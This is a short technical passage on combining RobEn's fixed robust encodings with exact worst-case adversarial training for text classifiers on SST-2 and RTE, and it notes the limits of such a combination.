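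A fixed encoder could make adversarial training easier, because it leaves fewer inputs to search. Most texts in RobEn's tests on SST-2 and RTE had fewer than nine reachable encodings. For those texts, a developer could run g on every encoding and train on the worst:

min_θ Σᵢ max L(g_θ(z), yᵢ), with the maximum over all reachable encodings z of xᵢ

Adversarial training on RobEn's encodings could compute the worst-case loss exactly, by checking every encoding that altered versions of a text can produce, instead of estimating it with a search. RobEn's classifiers trained only on the encoding of the unaltered text. Training on the other encodings too could reduce the gap between standard and robust accuracy, but it could not restore the distinctions between words that the encoder had merged. The combination would also need its own test, since adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training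 made an image network less robust.
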